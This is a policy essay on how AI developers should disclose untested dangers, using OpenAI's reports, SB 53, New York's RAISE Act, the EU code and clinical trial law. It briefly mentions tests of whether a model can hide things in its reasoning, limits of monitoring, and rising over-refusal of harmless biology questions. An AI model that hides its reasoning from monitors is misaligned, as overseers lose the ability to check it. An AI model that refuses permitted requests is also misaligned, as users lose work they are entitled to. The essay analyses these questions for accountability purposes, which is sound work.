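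Such marks can also change a total. OpenAI's August update lists 13 simulated attacks on computer networks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed ten and failed two, and the other is marked "n/a", again without explanation. OpenAI gives the pass rate as 83.3%, which is ten out of 12, while the other models' rates are out of 13. Counting the missing attack as a failure would lower the rate to 76.9%. All the other models in the table passed that attack, so GPT-5.6 Sol probably would have too, but the reader should not have to work this out.

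### A complete statement

The status table tells readers which earlier report to open and which claims they can check. They still cannot find out how OpenAI handled refusals, how many exploit challenges there were, or why it left out the reasoning tests. A full statement about new biological threats could have answered most of these questions for that danger:

> **Helping experts create new biological threats: assessed on another model only.** We did not run our four Critical tests on GPT-6 Luna (September 22 version). GPT-5.6 Sol (July version, without refusal training) scored below the threshold on all four. It came closest on virus shells, averaging 0.529 (±0.02) over five runs against a threshold of 0.600. We expect GPT-6 Luna to score lower, because it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests with refusals counted as correct for both models. The head of biological testing decided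 on September 15 not to test GPT-6 Luna directly. It will have our High safeguards but not our Critical ones. We will run the Critical tests on it if we train it further or replace any of the four tests.

The scores, the thresholds, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol and the level of safeguards come from OpenAI. OpenAI did not publish the version of GPT-5.6 Sol and its settings, the number of runs, the margin of error, the treatment of refusals, the person and date, or the conditions for a new test, so those details are invented. The company presumably knows most of the real ones and could have written the statement in a few minutes.

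### What should follow from a gap

The drug label used when trials included too few older patients also includes advice to start those patients at a low dose. An AI developer that writes "not assessed" or "inconclusive" should likewise say what it will do about the missing evidence. It can run or repeat the test before release, limit who may use the model, apply the safeguards it would use for a dangerous model, or accept the risk and name the person who accepted it.

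If a test is quick and the danger is serious, the developer should usually run the test. OpenAI had already run the reasoning tests on GPT-6 Sol for the same release, so running them on GPT-6 Luna would probably have been fairly easy. Until OpenAI runs them, it is safest to assume that GPT-6 Luna can hide things in its reasoning. Anyone monitoring the model should therefore watch its actions as well as its reasoning.

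Other tests, such as uplift trials in a real laboratory, can take months, and a company may not want to hold back a model for that long. Developers have therefore begun to treat some models as dangerous because they cannot rule the danger out.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters that block answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with tighter security against theft of the model. It had not established that the model could give serious help with such weapons, but it could no longer exclude this as clearly as it had for earlier models. It did rule out the next level of danger, so it did not apply the safeguards for that level.

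OpenAI uses similar language. Astra exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of the four High tests in biology, and OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. It added that laboratory trials "may ultimately change this conclusion".

This approach is safer because overestimating the danger causes some unnecessary inconvenience, while underestimating it could help someone build a weapon. It also lets the developer release the model while the evidence is still incomplete.

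Safeguards do inconvenience harmless users, though. On harmless biology questions, GPT-5.6 Luna refused too much in 1.1% of cases and GPT-6 Luna in 4.2%. OpenAI treated both models as High, so the label alone cannot explain the increase, but stricter safety training tends to have this effect. In July, OpenAI wrote that its new cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and acknowledged that they could also hinder harmless users. OpenAI lets those users retry a request on a less capable model, and vetted biology organizations can apply for fewer restrictions.

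Precaution can also remove the pressure to find out whether the danger is real. Once a company has paid for High safeguards, confirming the danger with an expensive laboratory trial would change nothing, so the company may keep putting the trial off. A precautionary decision should therefore name the evidence that would end it and the date when the company will review it.

The label also becomes less informative as more models receive it. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol as High in both biology and cybersecurity, but GPT-6 Sol completed almost twice as many ExploitGym challenges as GPT-6 Luna. Customers who see only "High" cannot tell the models apart. The statement should give the status (a description of the evidence) separately from the treatment (the company's response).

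As a precaution, treating a model as High is also little help if the model is actually Critical, so the developer still needs evidence about whether it reaches that level. For GPT-6 Luna in biology, all of that evidence comes from other models.

### Caveats added later

Developers sometimes publish a result first and its limits afterward. OpenAI released its report on Astra on September 3, 2026. On September 9 it expanded the alignment section and noted in the change log that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the clean results together with the remaining failures, the model's awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring.

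The note is correct, and OpenAI deserves credit for adding and dating it. But anyone who read the report in its first six days, when interest was probably highest, saw the clean results without the note. A customer who had already chosen Astra because of those results had no particular reason to check the change log.

A general warning is also easy to lose when someone copies a single number. On September 22, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Astra had not tried to attack the planted systems in its hacking test. Beside these results, it wrote only that they came from test conditions and did not represent normal use. Because the test ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, a reader could conclude that the models are even safer in practice. The September 9 warning that a model with no failures in a test may still fail elsewhere appears only in the main report.

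A developer can avoid this by stating the limit beside the number wherever the number appears. If the developer discovers a limit after publication, it should add that limit beside every affected number, including those in summaries and blog posts, and state whether any status or release decision has changed.

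## Checking the statements and requiring them by law

Developers who write such statements today do so largely by choice. California and the European Union have rules on how large AI companies report severe risks, and New York's rules take effect on January 1, 2027. None of these rules requires a company to tell the public which dangers it did not assess.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Must a company say which dangers it did not assess? |
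|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, as one way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Partly, and mainly to the regulator |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No, but the state may add reporting rules |

### California and New York

SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it.

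With every new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its framework, along with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers such incidents when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

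A company therefore reports the assessments it made and need not mention the ones it didn't make. If its framework contains no chemical test, it has no chemical result to summarize. If it commits in its framework to a chemical test for every model and then skips one, it breaks the law, but no clause requires it to disclose that it skipped the test.

The law is stricter about withheld results. A company may remove information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted original for five years. A removal described this way comes close to the status "assessed, result withheld".

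SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A developer that wrote "no significant risk from chemical weapons" without testing for it could be accused of breaking this rule, but it would be harder to accuse one that left chemical weapons out altogether. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

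The company also has a lot of influence over which models need a report. A "substantially modified" model needs a new one, and the company's own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial modification. OpenAI could argue, for instance, that GPT-5.4 Pro needed no report of its own because it was GPT-5.4 Thinking with more computing power. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than one the governor had vetoed the year before.

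New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same wording on assessments, redactions and misleading statements. Each repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026.

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI praised the original version of New York's RAISE Act for barring companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amended version drops that ban but creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that may consider additional reporting rules. That office could, without a new law, ask companies to state whether they assessed each danger and, if so, what they found.

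Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would set up federal evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### The European code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, goes much further. Companies that sign it must assess four risks for every model that the chapter covers:

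- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials
- loss of control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, in which a model distorts the beliefs or behavior of large groups or powerful decision-makers

For each one, the company has to run up-to-date tests and send all the relevant results to the EU's AI Office in a confidential or public model report. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. So in principle, no signatory should have to write "not assessed" beside any of the four.

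A report can still leave out an untested risk within a category. Chemical and biological weapons share an entry, and the code does not require a separate status for each. A company that tested only biology, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, could report many results under that heading without mentioning that it had not tested chemical risks. For risks outside the four categories, the company describes how it searched for them and which ones it identified, but it doesn't have to list the ones it considered and dropped.

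Other parts of the code do require companies to state what is missing. If no independent evaluator tested the model, the company must explain why the code allowed this. If the company lacks some of the required facts about a serious incident, it must say so in the incident report. The drafters could have applied the same rule to untested dangers.

The code also lets a company do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. For each risk, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or a minor gain that does not materially raise the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

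GPT-6 Luna might well qualify, since it scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on the three biology tests that readers can compare. GPT-5.5 Pro would be less likely to qualify, because it scored almost seven points above GPT-5.5 in biochemistry. The code also lists increased computing power at the time of use as a possible reason to update a model report. These are only illustrations, because the company would have to make its case for each risk.

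A company that relies on this exemption must justify it to the AI Office, so the regulator learns roughly what the status "assessed on another model only" would reveal. The public may learn nothing, because signatories publish a summary of a model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they need not publish one for a similarly safe model.

Companies must meet the AI Act's requirements even if they don't sign the voluntary Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may use other ways to show that they comply, and the Commission's power to demand information or recall models was due to begin on August 2, 2026.

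### What a legal duty achieved in medicine

Since 2007, US law has required companies and researchers to post the results of many clinical trials. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the requirement covers trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices, but not the earliest drug trials, small feasibility studies of devices, or studies that only observe patients. The sponsor, or a lead researcher it names, must register the trial and submit a summary of the results, generally within a year of the trial's completion.

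The measured rates of compliance vary widely:

| Group of trials | Share with results on ClinicalTrials.gov |
|---|---|
| Trials behind newly approved neuropsychiatric drugs, before the law applied | 10% (10 of 101) |
| Trials behind such drugs, after the law applied | 100% (41 of 41) |
| Trials at seven California universities that ended in 2014–2017 | 46% |
| Trials under US legal or funding mandates, from an earlier study | 77% |
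| Trials very likely covered by the law, 2026 analysis | 70.4% |

The first two rows come from *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*. Before the law applied, companies left ten of 29 unsuccessful trials unpublished and described another seven misleadingly. Afterward, they published all six unsuccessful trials, one of them misleadingly. This is encouraging, but with only six trials, the true share that go unpublished could still be as high as 39%. All these trials also supported drugs that won approval, when the FDA was already looking closely at the company, so the study does not show what happened to trials of drugs that did not win approval.

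The next two rows come from *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, which concludes that mandates seem to increase reporting even without fines. The comparison is some evidence for this, but the two groups of trials probably differ in other ways, such as how many staff their sponsors have for paperwork.

The latest figure is from the FDA (2026), which found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely covered and past their deadline. It did not say which years it examined. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials.

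The FDA can impose fines of up to $15,107 a day, or about $5.5 million for a year's delay, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*. But the July 2026 version of the agency's list of enforcement actions (FDA, *ClinicalTrials.gov*) listed no fines, only eight formal notices of noncompliance, the first from 2021. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

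Milder warnings, called preliminary notices, are more common. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, count 232 of them since 2013. Most recipients may then have posted their results, or the FDA may not have followed up. We can't tell which from the counts alone. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, asked the FDA to publish these notices and to impose fines. The FDA agreed to publish the notices but turned down the request for fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

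People also disagree about why results go missing. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accuses companies of suppressing unfavorable results. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold say the usual causes, in their experience, are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. Suppression and administrative lapses probably both occur, and naming a person responsible for each AI entry would help with the lapses.

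Medical companies can also have a duty to test, because the FDA approves some drugs and devices on condition that the company studies them further once they are on sale. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that many of these studies were behind schedule or overdue. A journal article summarized in RAPS's *Study* found that companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and had published the vast majority of the results.

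These findings are compatible, because a company can finish a study late. A late result is still useful for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so a test result that comes two years late would be of almost no use. AI rules would need deadlines tied to release, and a penalty for missing one would have to take effect while people still use the model.

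### How a disclosure rule can discourage testing

Posting rules can also discourage testing. Economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that if sellers must disclose their test results, they may decide not to test.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that models' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a developer earns $100 million multiplied by the score customers expect. Without any information, customers expect 0.5, so the developer earns $50 million. A test costs $5 million, and outsiders can't see whether a developer has run it.

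In the first case, no law requires disclosure. If customers assumed that silent developers had not tested, a developer could test in secret, publish any score above 0.5 and hide anything lower. It would publish half the time, with an average score of 0.75, and otherwise customers would still expect 0.5. It would earn $62.5 million on average, or $57.5 million after paying for the test. This is more than the $50 million it would earn without testing, so every developer would test.

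Customers who understand this would treat silence as a sign of a bad result. Developers would then publish all but the very worst scores, by the unraveling process described earlier. They would earn $45 million on average, since scores average 0.5 and the test costs $5 million. A developer that skipped the test would earn far less, because customers would not believe that it had skipped it.

Now suppose a law requires developers to publish every test result, and all of them obey. A developer that publishes nothing must not have tested, so customers don't suspect a hidden result and expect 0.5. That developer earns $50 million, while one that tests still averages $45 million. So no developer tests, and customers know less than they did without the law.

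The law would work better if it also imposed a cost on developers for not testing. Suppose a developer must apply safeguards costing $20 million to any model that scores below 0.3 and to any model it has not tested. The developer then earns $30 million from an untested model and an average of $39 million from a tested one, because a tested model needs the safeguards only 30% of the time.

| Rule | Earnings without a test | Average earnings with a test |
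|---|---|---|
| No disclosure law, suspicious customers | Close to $0 | $45 million |
| Publish every result | $50 million | $45 million |
| Publish every result, and treat untested models as dangerous | $30 million | $39 million |
| Test every model and publish the result | Not allowed | $45 million |

The first row assumes that customers penalize developers who don't publish safety results, but real customers often don't seem to. The nine Chinese companies in the SemiAnalysis count published safety results for very few of their models, which suggests that they lose little business by not publishing. If customers don't penalize them, developers may have little commercial reason to test, even if no law requires disclosure. They may still test for other reasons, such as fear of an accident or the need to decide on safeguards.

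The second row assumes that every developer obeys the rule. In medicine, results are missing for almost 30% of the trials that the law very likely covers. If some developers break the rule, a customer who sees no result cannot be sure that no test took place, so the developer's silence remains somewhat suspicious, as in Dye's model.

SB 53 partly shares the weakness in the second row. A company must summarize the assessments it conducts under its framework, but it largely decides what the framework contains. It could try a new test privately and add it to the framework only if the results looked good. This gives the company a reason to promise fewer tests than it could run, though it cannot drop testing altogether, because it must describe how it judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

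A duty to test removes that option, but it may tempt companies to run a weak test. Ten clean runs would satisfy a rule that required only "a test", yet a 26% rate of dangerous behavior would still be within the margin of error. The rule therefore has to require a detection limit or set a standard for the work. The EU code sets a standard. It calls for a serious effort to bring out a model's abilities and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

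A duty to declare "not assessed" is less burdensome, since it doesn't require developers to run any assessments. The declaration gives customers new information only if some developers hide results. A developer with a bad score could then no longer stay silent. It would have to report the score, admit that it is withholding it, or falsely write "not assessed". SB 53 already bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the attorney general would have a specific statement to challenge.

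Declarations alone would not persuade developers to test more. A developer may also avoid a test because it suspects the result would be bad, perhaps after seeing how an early version of the model behaved. Regulators can require safeguards against a serious danger until the developer has tested for it, as in the third row.

New York's office could combine these ideas in a short reporting rule:

> For each danger in the legal definition of catastrophic risk, and separately for each type of weapon in it, the developer shall state whether it assessed the model for that danger, what the result was or why there is none, and which safeguards it applies as a consequence.

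The office would need lawyers to check how far its powers extend. Enforcing safeguards might require a new law, but asking companies to describe them looks much like the reporting the act already allows.

### Whether candid companies are punished

Suppose one developer publishes ten entries and marks three of them "not assessed", while its rival publishes a page of praise for its own new model. A journalist can write a story about the first developer's three gaps in an afternoon. The journalist would have to build a coverage table and ask the rival about each empty cell to write the same story about it.

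The Future of Life Institute was able to fault Anthropic for leaving out a human uplift trial because Anthropic had published enough for outsiders to notice the omission. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does not seem to give a company any credit for admitting that it skipped a risk evaluation. A lawyer might also advise against such an admission, since a plaintiff could quote it after an accident.

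Companies that stay silent also face some criticism. The Future of Life Institute criticized DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for poor disclosure. Nobody seems to have measured whether companies lose customers by being candid.

Raters can change their scoring without any new law. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on how well they described the circumstances of the evaluation, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. A report could earn the full 2 points for the item on review if it stated that nobody had reviewed the evaluation and explained why. Other indexes could likewise score "not assessed, with a reason" above a blank, and score the quality of the testing separately.

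A law that applies to every company, including smaller ones, would help more, because the rival would have to fill in the same ten entries. Under SB 53, a developer with revenue below $500 million must publish basic facts about a frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses, but need not summarize any risk assessments. Companies that train their models with less computing power have none of these duties. A small developer could therefore say nothing about what it had not assessed while a larger competitor listed its gaps.

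Lawmakers could also protect honest admissions, for example by barring courts from treating "not assessed" alone as proof of negligence. But a company that knew of a serious danger, skipped a cheap test and released the model without safeguards should still be held responsible for that decision.

### Confirming that a test took place

Mandatory entries will tempt some developers to report negative findings for risks that nobody assessed, as the trainee doctors' notes suggest. Auditors therefore need records that a developer cannot easily invent afterward.

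The software that runs a test can automatically log the date, the exact model version, the question file, the settings and the number of completed runs. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous one, which is a short code like the one a developer would use to seal a test plan. If someone later changes or deletes an entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. A developer could still rewrite the log from that point on, so it should send the latest hash to an outside body every day.

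An auditor can learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose a company's reports contain 40 negative results, and four of them have no real test behind them. An auditor who picks ten at random and asks for the logs has about a 70% chance of catching at least one of the four. If the auditor finds a false entry, they can check the other 30 results.

Logs are less useful for confirming that a developer did *not* run a test. One genuine entry is enough to prove that a test happened, but ruling a test out requires a complete log, and the developer might have run it on another system. Computing bills would rarely reveal such a test, because asking a model a few hundred questions uses a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it.

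Employees are often the only people who would know that a company's "not assessed" is false. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer who had seen a hidden result could therefore report the false statement. These provisions do not give contractors or other employees the same protection.

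Regulators also need a right to see the records. Signatories of the EU code must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and give them to the AI Office on request. SB 53 requires companies to keep the information they redact, but it doesn't set up routine inspections. Even a perfect log shows only that a test ran, so someone with technical knowledge still has to judge whether the test could have found the danger.

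### Statements from outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can confirm a test in their own words. This is strongest when they publish on their own websites, where the developer cannot edit or remove the text. They can do so even if the results have to stay secret. An invented example:

> We tested the August 7 version of this model for help with chemical weapons from August 10 to August 21, with safeguards off. We did not test for help with nuclear weapons. The developer paid for our work. It could remove confidential details from our report but could not change our conclusions.

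The last two sentences matter because evaluators usually depend on the developer, which decides whether to invite them, which version of the model they receive and how long they have to test it. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may worry that it won't be invited to test the next model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, which let readers take this into account.

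Such disclosure was rare in the reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, which date from 2023 to early 2025. On average, the reports scored 0.35 out of 2 for describing the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for explaining how the company or institution had chosen and paid them. Seventeen of the 20 reports scored 0 on the second measure, including all seven from METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. A 0 means that readers had no information to rule out a conflict of interest, not that the evaluator had one.

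The EU code tries to make evaluators less dependent on developers. After release, signatories must give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and their disclosure policies generally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections do not apply to a model that counts as similarly safe or safer, so outsiders may have no right to check the comparison used to exempt it.

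The code requires outside testing before release unless the model qualifies for that exemption or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. Evaluators must have adequate time, and the suggested 20 business days is far longer than the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra. A company in a hurry might still offer less time and argue that the test was simple. The evaluator should therefore state how long it had and which planned tests it could not finish.

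### Confirming that a withheld result exists

In the STREAM standard, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that an outside body vouch in the model report for results too sensitive to publish. They suggest this for details especially likely to help an attacker, and also allow it for other details when developers reasonably believe that publishing them would not be in the public interest.

Developers could abuse that freedom by calling an embarrassing result sensitive. To prevent this, the outside body should confirm that the reason for secrecy is sound and state what it saw. A government institute that reran the test knows much more than one that read the raw answers, and one that saw only a slide with a score can confirm very little.

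The public statement can usually say whether the result crossed the developer's threshold, since this doesn't show an attacker how to do harm. If including this is optional, developers with good results will ask for it and those with bad results will leave it out. Some readers will notice the omission, but many will see a government institute's name and assume the result was good. A standard form that requires an answer, with "we may not say" as one of the options, avoids this problem.

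In a few cases, publishing even the verdict could be dangerous. For example, announcing that a freely downloadable model could help with an obscure kind of weapon might direct attackers to the model. In such cases, the institute should tell the responsible authorities in private and publish only that it has seen the result. Readers would have to trust the institute, and they would have more reason to do so if a second body, such as a foreign institute, had checked the same files.

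Attesting bodies may also want to stay on good terms with developers, since many rely on voluntary access to new models. A developer that receives an unwelcome statement could look for a more agreeable body and publish only the second body's statement. Each body could guard against this by publishing a list of every request it accepts, with the model and the date, and later noting whether it issued a statement.
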